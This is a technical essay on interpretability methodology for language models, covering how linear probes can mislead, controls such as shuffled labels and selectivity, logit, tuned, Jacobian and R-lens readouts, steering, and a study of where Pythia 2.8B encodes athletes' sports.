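A flat boundary in a high-dimensional space can separate almost any small set of points, however they are labelled. Cover's theorem gives the exact count. For N points in general position in d dimensions, a boundary through the origin can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is all of them when N is at most d and exactly half when N is 2d. Well above 2d it is almost none. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 dimensions, where one boundary can separate virtually any labelling of up to about 2,000 points. The stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries. If someone assigned the 2,000 athletes to sports by coin flips, a linear probe could still fit every one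 of them.

Accuracy on the training athletes is therefore worthless as evidence. Chance patterns in the training set lower held-out accuracy, because weights that fit them predict new athletes badly. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which probed activations with 5,376 entries, the score on one control rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With further data, it reached 0.886 on families of examples that the probe had not seen. A low score at an early layer may thus only reflect too few training names, particularly if the layer encodes the concept weakly. Plotting accuracy against the number of training names shows whether it is still rising.

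### Choosing the layer

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best result. If they choose the layer by its test score, that score is too high, because a layer can score highest by chance. For example, if a 32-layer model has no readable information about the sport and the test set has 100 athletes, each layer's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the layers varied independently, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average.

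*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict whether its answers to medical questions were correct. The scores were AUROCs, the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. When the training labels were shuffled, the average score over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77. A best-layer score should therefore be compared with the best-layer score from a shuffled run rather than with 0.5.

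The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, then needs two nested loops. The inner loop selects the layer and other settings, and the outer loop scores the result. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that a single loop cannot do both, because the best score reflects both real signal and favourable noise.

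The effect of choosing the layer on test data varies a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied networks trained on recordings of brain activity, found that it inflated the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to do better than the output, but did worse when the layer was chosen on validation data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found much less inflation, between 0.001 and 0.019 on average for each task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation and found a bias of 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. So for language models with reasonably large test sets, the inflation is usually too small to create a strong result, though it could create a weak one.

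Searching for the earliest readable layer involves the same kind of selection. If researchers test ten independent layers that carry no information, each at the 5% significance level, and report the first that passes, they will report a false success about 40% of the time. Neighbouring layers are highly correlated, which lowers that figure, but an early layer that passes while those after it fail is probably a fluke.

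### Shuffled labels and text baselines

A properly measured held-out score can still have several explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the accepted view that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and test it on the true labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this to check whether held-out accuracy depends on the match between labels and activations, or only on the label balance and the fitting procedure. A few shuffles give only a coarse test. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that with 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the real probe must beat all 20 shuffled probes to reach it.

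In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four abstract concepts, including ambition and envy, on texts that did or did not express them. They randomized either the labels or the tokens fed to the model, but kept the original test set. A sharp drop in test performance with random tokens indicates that the probe relies on information in the activations.

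Shuffling destroys every relation between names and sports, including uninteresting ones. If many baseball players in the sample have Spanish surnames, a probe can succeed by detecting Spanish surnames and still fail on shuffled labels. *Learning to Read Out* addresses this by shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and other surface properties, so that those properties stay predictive. Another option is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses one based on word counts, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses one based on counts of two- to four-character strings in names. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a classifier using ten surface features of the written answer outperformed a probe on the activations, scoring 0.947 against 0.818 under the stricter judge-made labels.

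### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing individual words. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category and used it wherever that word occurred, so "dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always a preposition. Because the categories are random, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

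The experiment used ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers and has two layers above its word embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the control labels, which are random, right. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP probe, which is a small neural network with one hidden layer, got 97.3% of the real labels right, but it also got 92.8% of the control labels right, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because it learned the random labels so well, its 0.1-point gain on the real task isn't evidence that it found more grammar.

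| Layer | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | MLP | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | MLP | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

Layer 1 gives slightly higher probe accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1 because it is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut. Any comparison of early with late layers faces the same problem.

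Control tasks have drawn two main objections. Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, so the best control classifier simply memorizes labels and the task does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy can come only from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random labels. Selectivity would have ranked it worst among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

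For athletes, a control task needs a different design. If each athlete gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of athletes outside the training set, so control accuracy would be at chance and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. The random labels have to be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test sets, such as first names, so that every "Michael" gets the same random sport. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea by assigning one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could exploit the position an activation came from.

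### Untrained networks and description length

The first and fourth rows of the table come from a network with ELMo's trained word embeddings but random weights above them. It had learned nothing about context, yet a linear probe on it was nearly as accurate as one on ELMo. Random layers still mix neighbouring words, and a probe can use this mixing. Comparing a trained early layer with a random one on top of the same embeddings shows how much that layer's training contributed. In the EEG study, a middle layer had an apparent advantage of 0.202. The advantage remained after proper layer selection but also appeared in the untrained version, so it came from the architecture.

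Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and that she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the measure, she sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With K classes, the total cost is

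t₁ log₂ K − sum of log₂ p(correct label),

where p is the probability that the current probe gives to each later label.

Suppose a probe is trained to predict which of two sports each of 100 athletes plays. Encoding the first 10 labels takes 10 bits. If the probe, trained on those 10, then gives the correct sport a probability of 0.7 for each of the next 30 athletes, their labels take about 15 bits. If it gives 0.9 for each of the last 60 after retraining on the first 40, those take about 9 bits. The total is about 35 bits, compared with 100 without a probe. At another layer, where the probe learns nothing from the first 10 athletes but still reaches 0.9 after 40, the total would be about 49 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the sport is harder to extract from the second layer.

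On ELMo's embeddings, Voita and Titov found that an MLP probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was longer (302 kilobits compared with 173). In another experiment, the first trained layer beat a random one by only 2 points of accuracy, but the code was 50% longer with the random layer. They also repeated the control-task comparison on the embeddings with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

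### Matched dimensions and held-out groups

Activations have the same number of entries at every layer of a transformer, but a researcher may want to compare them with something narrower, such as 300-dimensional word vectors. A probe on the wider representation has more weights and could score higher for that reason alone, so researchers usually compress both to the same number of dimensions. Abdelwahab and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and still got good accuracy on Llama-3-8B with fewer than 80 dimensions, down from 4,096. Their probes are therefore unlikely to have succeeded just because of their size. If a probe fails after compression, the concept may still be encoded along a low-variance direction that the compression discarded.

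Even when the data are split by athlete, a probe can rely on something that athletes share. If most of the Dominican athletes in the sample play baseball, a probe can learn to recognise Dominican names and do well on Dominican athletes it has never seen. Holding out whole nationalities tests for this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* similarly holds out entire types of scenario. *How High Is 0.6?* notes that when the Llama-2 location probes had to predict places in New York boroughs absent from their training data, they did only slightly better than chance. They had apparently learned which borough a name belonged to, but little about where the boroughs lie relative to one another. However, a probe can also fail on a held-out group because that group differs in other ways, even if the concept is readable within each group.

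### How powerful should a probe be?

Researchers still disagree about whether probes should be restricted to weighted sums. Some worry that a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang found a likely example in their probes' errors. Their MLP probe often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, although the correct label was singular. They suggest that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a proof that with a complex enough mapping, even a randomly initialized network can appear to implement an algorithm of the researcher's choice. The survey recommends using the least expressive probe that works, unless there is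 a reason to use a more expressive one, along with control tasks and repeated runs with different seeds and splits.

But a simple probe can miss information that is present, as in the four-name example. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word another word depends on grammatically. Their best MLP probe was more accurate than a simpler bilinear one, 92.8% against 91.0%, even after they tuned both for selectivity. They concluded that the simpler probe could not access some information about sentence structure.

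Sun and colleagues tested whether their probes were adding the numbers themselves. At layer 5 of 26, MLP probes recovered the digits of the two numbers with 88–100% accuracy, so the information needed to compute the sum was already available. But probes for the true sum succeeded only in much later layers, which suggests that the model's own computation had made the sum readable. The test is not conclusive, because a small probe with 560 training examples may be unable to learn addition even from perfect inputs.

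The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe often matters less in practice than in theory. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that MLP probes raised accuracy but led to the same conclusions as linear ones. Testing whether a concept is linearly readable requires a linear probe by definition. A nonlinear probe is then useful mainly after a linear one has failed, to check whether the information might be present in another form.

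The risk that a probe learns to compute a concept itself, instead of reading it from the activations, also depends on the concept. A probe can learn to add or to tag nouns from examples, but training on other athletes cannot teach it what sport Michael Jordan plays. If it classifies athletes left out of training more accurately than the surface features of their names would allow, the knowledge must have come from the model. For facts about named entities, those surface features are therefore a more serious alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy than the power of the probe.

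## Why does the model's own output readout fail in early layers?

A trained probe needs labelled examples, and it can learn things from the labels that the model doesn't encode. The model's own linear readout, the unembedding, needs no labels or extra training. It turns the final activation into a score for every token, and we can apply it to earlier activations too. In many models, the early layers give nonsense, but this is only weak evidence that they contain no output concepts.

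### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens. If norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the lens at layer l gives

softmax(W_U norm(h(l))).

Applying the model's output readout to an intermediate layer gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, these predictions typically started as nonsense, became words of roughly the right kind, and then settled on the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate prediction was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive".

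nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this works at all. A residual connection leaves the stream as it is unless a layer changes it, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both encourage a model to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, but neither forces it to. A network could do exactly the same computation while rotating the vector at every layer. No information would be lost, and a probe trained on any one layer would do as well as before, but the unembedding would no longer match the early activations.

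How well the lens works depends heavily on the model. In the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. One likely cause is that what later layers add to the residual stream does not average to zero, so leaving it out removes a constant that the model relies on.

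The lens also doesn't account for information that later layers erase. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J that write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, which removes information from the residual stream. The rest of the thesis is about properties of the input, such as parts of speech.

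The lens has a more basic problem with an athlete's sport because it predicts the next token. At "Jordan", even a perfect lens would show "plays". At "of", it should show the sport, but attention mostly brings that information there in later layers.

Researchers also usually count the lens as correct only if the right token scores highest in the whole vocabulary. Suppose that it gives these scores at "of" in some early layer:

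| Athlete | "the" | "basketball" | "baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 9.0 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Babe Ruth | 9.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The lens's top guess is "the" for both Jordan and Ruth, so its accuracy is 0%. But the "basketball" score minus the "baseball" score is 1.1 for Jordan and −1.3 for Ruth, so the sign of the difference classifies both correctly. This difference is a weighted sum of the normalized activation's components, with weights taken directly from the unembedding. A linear probe with those weights can therefore succeed even when the lens has zero accuracy.

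### Translating between layers

If the coordinates change with depth, a matrix fitted to data may be able to translate them. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, chose a matrix A for each layer to minimize

sum over examples of ‖A h(l) − h(L)‖²

and then applied the model's readout to A h(l). Setting A to the identity matrix gives the logit lens again. They fitted the maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using one random position in each, and tested them on another 3,000.

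In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top guess from the early layers matched the model's top prediction 28–45% of the time. The fitted map beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to about 44. The contrast was sharper in the 24-layer BERT, which fills in masked words. The logit lens scored close to zero in the first ten layers, while the fitted map was right more than a quarter of the time from layer 3.

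So early activations contain a good deal of linearly readable information about the next token that the logit lens misses. However, many next tokens are easy to guess from the current token alone. For instance, a matrix can learn that "States" often follows "United". An average over random positions is therefore weak evidence about whether early activations encode something like a sport, which the model has to look up.

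The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a constant vector and uses a different training target:

softmax(W_U norm(A h(l) + b)).

The term b approximates the average of the missing writes, and A translates the coordinates. Training adjusts both so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, whereas Yom Din and colleagues fitted their map to reproduce the final activation itself. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. A translation trained for one layer also worked fairly well in neighbouring layers, but it worked worse the more the two layers' covariance matrices differed (a rank correlation of −0.78). This would be expected if the coordinates shift gradually with depth.

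The table compares these methods with a concept probe and with the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that uses derivatives.

| Readout | Score | Fitted to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U norm(h(l)) | Nothing | What would the model predict if later layers wrote nothing? |
| Linear map | W_U norm(A h(l)) | Final activations | What final activation usually follows this one? |
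| Tuned lens | W_U norm(A h(l) + b) | The model's predictions | What is the model likely to predict next? |
| Jacobian lens | W_U norm(J h(l)) | Average derivatives | Which words does this activation make more likely, now or later? |
| Concept probe | w·h(l) + b | Labels for one concept | Can a weighted sum tell these examples apart? |

Unlike a probe, which is trained to detect a chosen concept, the lenses can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, but only those that correspond to a vocabulary token.

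When the choice is between two tokens, every lens in the table is a special case of a linear probe, at least in models that use RMSNorm. Let r be the positive number by which RMSNorm divides the vector, and let G be the diagonal matrix that does its learned rescaling. If u is the unembedding vector for "basketball" minus the one for "baseball", the tuned lens prefers "basketball" when

u·G(A h(l) + b)/r > 0.

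Dividing by r doesn't change the sign, so the condition is v·h(l) + c > 0, where v = AᵀGu and c = u·Gb. This is a linear probe with predetermined weights. If any lens separates the two sports on held-out athletes, then some linear probe does too, but a lens that fails rules out only one choice of weights.

None of these lenses can perform the model's lookup either. In the four-name example, no matrix can compute the sport from the two bits before an MLP has combined the first and last names.

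### Zero accuracy through layer 15

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how the logit lens's accuracy changes with depth in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The test used five families of prompts with single-token answers, with 348 to 831 prompts per family. The logit lens counted as correct when it ranked the right answer first among about 256,000 tokens.

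For comparison, Billa trained a nonlinear probe on each layer, using 80% of the prompts in a family, with the correct answers as labels. In each probe, a small MLP f with about 2.4 million weights computes a correction to h(l), and the model's own readout decodes h(l) + f(h(l)).

| Family | Example | Model's accuracy | Best logit lens | Best MLP probe | Lens first above 10% | MLP first above 50% |
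|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 78% | 71% (layer 24) | 95% | Layer 19 | Layer 1 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 66% | 69% (layer 23) | 90% | Layer 21 | Layer 11 |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 60% | 28% (layer 25) | 100% | Layer 22 | Layer 7 |
| Word changes | "The opposite of hot is" | 62% | 51% (layer 24) | 65% | Layer 18 | Layer 19 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 72% | 45% (layer 24) | 63% | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |

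The lens scored exactly zero at layers 0 to 15 in all five families, although the MLP probe had already reached 91% on sequences at layer 5. Lens accuracy also rose late in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, staying at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers. Mamba and RWKV, two language models that are not transformers, showed the same late rise.

Billa calls the interval between the two thresholds a "crystallization gap" and concludes that the concept is present there but nonlinearly encoded. In this argument, "linear" refers only to alignment with the unembedding, which Billa distinguishes from "general linear decodability".

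### Are the early concepts really nonlinear?

Showing that an encoding is nonlinear would require training a linear correction on the same prompts and finding that it fails where the MLP succeeds. The study doesn't include that comparison, and for sequences a linear correction would probably succeed. Days, months and letters are small sets, so the same step, such as Wednesday to Thursday, is likely to occur in both training and test prompts. Once attention has copied "Wednesday" to the last position, a probe can learn from the labels that the answer is "Thursday". A linear map can learn this too if the vectors for the items are linearly independent. The 91% at layer 5 may therefore show only that the stream contains the previous item and that the probe has learned which item follows it.

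The differences between the families fit this explanation. The MLP decodes the answer much earlier than the model's own readout on arithmetic, sequences and geography, where there are few distinct answers or where facts about the same place can appear in several prompts. It decodes no earlier on opposites, plurals and analogies, where knowing the training answers helps less with a new word. Billa suggests that these last two families are naturally aligned with the unembedding. The data don't rule out either explanation, but the second leaves open why the model would treat opposites so differently from capitals.

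The geography prompts give the clearest sign that training the probe added something, because the probe gets every prompt right while the model gets only 60%. The probe may have learned facts from prompts about the same countries, or it may have learned what kind of answer counts as correct. Given a prompt about Big Ben's location, Gemma continues with "a historic area of London", which is sensible but counts as wrong if the expected token is "London". A correction that suppresses words like "a" would raise the score without adding any geographic knowledge. In either case, the 72-point gap between the MLP and the lens doesn't measure nonlinear encoding.

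The paper's own tuned-lens results also show that a linear map recovers much of what the logit lens misses. Billa trained tuned lenses for three models on 100 million tokens of web text. At layer 22, the tuned lens raised geography accuracy from 26% to 70%, higher than the model's own score. The lenses made concepts readable 2 to 5 layers earlier but did not close the gap, which Billa takes as confirmation that the encoding is nonlinear. However, a tuned lens might recover more if trained on questions about countries rather than general text.

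Billa reports that logistic regression probes, which are linear, had a cross-validated accuracy above 93% at every layer in all five families. Billa discounts this result, arguing that a flat boundary in 2,304 dimensions can separate any two groups. That is true of small training sets, but it doesn't explain high accuracy on held-out prompts.

Unequal group sizes are a more likely explanation. The probes apparently had to separate prompts with one chosen answer from all the others in the family. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the chosen answer, "November", so a classifier that always says "other" is right 97.7% of the time. Such a classifier is right 99% of the time on word changes and analogies, 90% on geography and 88% on arithmetic. An accuracy of 93% is therefore poor evidence either that a linear probe succeeds at layer 0 or that it merely overfits.

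The text also puts the MLP probe above 0.7 at layer 15 in every family, but in the tables it never exceeds 0.65 on word changes or analogies. After the last layer, the logit lens is by definition the model's own readout, so its accuracy should equal the model's. But it is 57% instead of 66% for arithmetic, and close to zero for geography in Qwen. Billa traces the drop in Qwen to a mismatch in normalization, because the tuned lens removes it there. The tuned lens does not remove the drop in Gemma, and the paper suggests that Gemma's last layer represents concepts differently. But a different representation could not make the model's own readout differ from the model's output. The software may instead have already normalized the last activation before the lens normalized it again. This wouldn't affect the zeros in the early layers, but the last-layer figures are unreliable.

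### Where steering works

Billa mainly set out to predict where steering works. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the output. For each layer, Billa averaged the activations of prompts with the chosen answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the other prompts' activations. Billa then measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

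Layers with higher lens accuracy gave stronger steering. Within each family, the rank correlation across the 26 layers was between 0.72 and 0.87. Because both increase with depth, a partial correlation controlling for layer number was also computed, and it was 0.51 for all families together. For geography alone, it was 0.37 and not statistically significant. At layer 13, steering had almost no effect in any family. In a separate demonstration, adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13 did not change the answer.

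Billa also compared 24 two-way concepts, such as solid or liquid, in five models. Steering worked better for concepts with a higher best lens accuracy, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Steering had almost no effect for "even" or "odd", despite a best lens accuracy of about 27%, because the readout of the steering vector ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

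The logit lens was better than the tuned lens for choosing a layer to steer. It identified the best layer, or one almost as good, in four of the five families, although it failed on geography until Billa excluded the unreliable last layer. The tuned lens worked well only for geography, and fairly well for word changes. In arithmetic, steering at the layer it indicated slightly lowered the probability of the answer.

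Billa proposes that adding a vector d changes the output scores by roughly what the readout gives for d alone. If so, steering works when that readout favours the right token. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to transform the vector, but at layer 5 of 26, another 20 layers will transform it. The study also found that steering was weaker at layers where small random changes affected the output more strongly (a correlation of −0.71).

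So the logit lens identifies layers where an added vector reaches the output more or less intact. This is useful to know before steering a model, but it doesn't show where the information first appears. A probe could read a concept correctly at layer 5 even if adding the difference between two average activations there has no useful effect.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow an activation. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead estimates which outputs the activation promotes. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, showing how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer, the lens uses

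J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t).

Here t is the position of the activation, and t′ is t or any later position. The average is over positions and 1,000 text passages. The lens then applies the model's usual readout to J(l)h(l).

The final residual stream is the early one plus what the later layers add, so for t′ = t the derivative is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of those additions. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. For later positions, the derivative has no identity term because one position can affect another only through attention.

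The Jacobian lens differs most clearly from the tuned lens when the model has to work out an intermediate step. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and ranked "Mars" lower, because it had learned to predict the output from early clues. Over six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered more of them than either alternative. Swapping two concepts along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's answer more often.

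Including later positions matters for names, because "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan" but a likely one soon afterwards. A researcher Anthropic invited to review the work publicly noted that versions restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in these tests. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from looking at future words rather than from correcting the coordinates. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on the 64-layer Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages. The reviewer concludes that the lens is good for suggesting hypotheses about what a model represents but less suited to confirming them, partly because many concepts have no single-token name and because the averaging makes the directions noisy.

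### Does the method break down, or is there little to read?

The Jacobian lens works in earlier layers than the logit lens, but its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, which is the basis for the cut-off for "early" layers. In these layers, almost none of its top tokens match the model's next-token prediction. Its scores over a large sample of text are also roughly normally distributed, without the sharp peaks that appear in later layers. Several of these measures change together at about 38% of the network's depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. The lens may fail to detect concepts that are there, or the early stream may contain few concepts that are linearly accessible, relevant to later computation and expressible in words.

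The four-name example shows how an average derivative can miss a real effect. Suppose the model computes the sport as a + b − 2ab, where a is the first-name bit and b is the last-name bit. The derivative with respect to b is 1 − 2a, which is +1 for Alex and −1 for Sam. If both first names are equally common, the average is zero. The lens then shows no effect, even though the model uses the last name in every case. This cancellation is a bigger risk in early layers, because more nonlinear computation lies between them and the output. It could also help explain why the early lens vectors vary along only a small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

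An experiment with ambiguous words suggests that the change at 38% of the depth occurs in the model itself and isn't just a fault of the lens. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and followed the activation through the layers. In early layers, the activation moved steadily between the two countries as the proportions of the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so the ambiguity seems to be resolved in the model around that point. The early activations did encode how much of each country the mixture contained, but that information was already in the input, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts about the country can be read that early.

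The Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens gave that token a median rank in the thousands, compared with 43 or better for the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference.

The Jacobian lens's poor results on GPT-2 are mostly unsurprising, because it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Anthropic's comparison, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The GPT-2 test did not measure whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts. However, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have an advantage, and this counts against the method, at least in small models.

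The test also revealed two problems with the measurements. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each passage out of the fit improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so early-layer readings depend heavily on how the lens is fitted. A cruder version of the lens, with 99% of its matrix entries set to zero, appeared to perform better at 7 of 11 layers, but it was producing mostly commas and other filler, which rank well because they are common.

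The R-lens, a variant published in August 2026, provides the strongest evidence that early layers contain something for a lens to find. It changes how derivatives pass back through the layers without changing the model's forward computation. It treats the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as constants. Where an MLP multiplies two branches, the R-lens gives each branch half the credit. These rules reduce errors that would otherwise build up over many layers, so they should help most in the early ones.

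In the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the word "Jordan" in layer 4, while the Jacobian lens first shows it there in layer 20. At the word "sushi", the R-lens shows "Japan" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens shows it in layer 14. Across five types of prompt, the R-lens recovered more of the expected concepts than the Jacobian lens in all but the smallest models tested, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. Its early readouts also contained far fewer meaningless tokens.

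These results are good evidence that some concepts are readable in the early layers. They don't show how many, because the individual examples may be unusually favourable and "sushi" may be associated with Japan from the embedding onwards. There is also some evidence that the directions affect the model's answers. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the other lenses' directions did, in nearly every model. But the first half includes many layers after the first third, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the early layers.

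The R-lens tests also included linear probes trained to distinguish ten concepts within a category. In most categories, the probes reached at least 99% accuracy at an earlier layer than either lens first showed the concept. The R-lens came much closer to the probes than the other lens did, and for landmarks it showed the concept before the probes reached that accuracy. The probes are only a rough comparison, because a probe that has to distinguish just ten famous athletes can get a perfect score using their names, without any information about their sports.

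## How early can a named entity's category be read?

Testing whether a model has looked up an athlete's sport, and not just recognised the name, requires far more than ten athletes, with many in each sport. In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and two colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test of Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, in the five-post series *Fact Finding*. By layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the model, a linear probe at the final name token correctly identified the sport, out of three, for about 90% of the athletes.

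The team numbered the layers from 0 to 31, so layer 0 is the first attention and MLP layer, which comes after the token embeddings.

### 1,500 athletes, three sports

To study how a model stores facts, the team chose athletes' sports because a single name token seldom reveals the sport. The model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan" before it can recall the sport. From a larger set of athletes in Wikidata, a public database, the team kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that did this for many athletes.

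Each prompt began with the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by the athlete's name and "plays the sport of". The example made the model much more accurate, and using golf did not bias it toward any of the three possible answers.

To find the components that produce the answer, the team replaced each attention head's and each MLP's output at the last token with its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They changed only what reached the unembedding directly, so later layers could not react to the swap. Only a few components mattered, and the attention heads among them mostly attended from the last token to the final name token. These heads raised the correct sport's score without further processing, which strongly suggests that the residual stream at the final name token already encoded the sport.

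The most important head was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). It carries the sport to the last token and also writes it at the name, where several later heads read it.

### A probe made from the model's own weights

What an attention head copies from a position is a linear function of the normalized stream there. Let M be the matrix that L16H20 applies, h the normalized stream at the name, and u the unembedding vector for "basketball". When the head attends to the name, it changes the score for "basketball" by an amount proportional to

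u·(Mh) = (Mᵀu)·h.

This is a weighted sum of the entries of h, with weights Mᵀu. Doing the same for "baseball" and "football" gives a linear probe with three outputs. The probe needs no labelled athletes because all its weights come from the model. The team set the constants by subtracting the average activation before applying the weights.

When this probe replaced everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell from 100% (a result of the filter) to 98%. Part of the loss occurs because some athletes can be identified before their name ends, for instance from the first four of five tokens. For some athletes, L16H20 attends to an earlier name token, whereas the probe always reads the last one.

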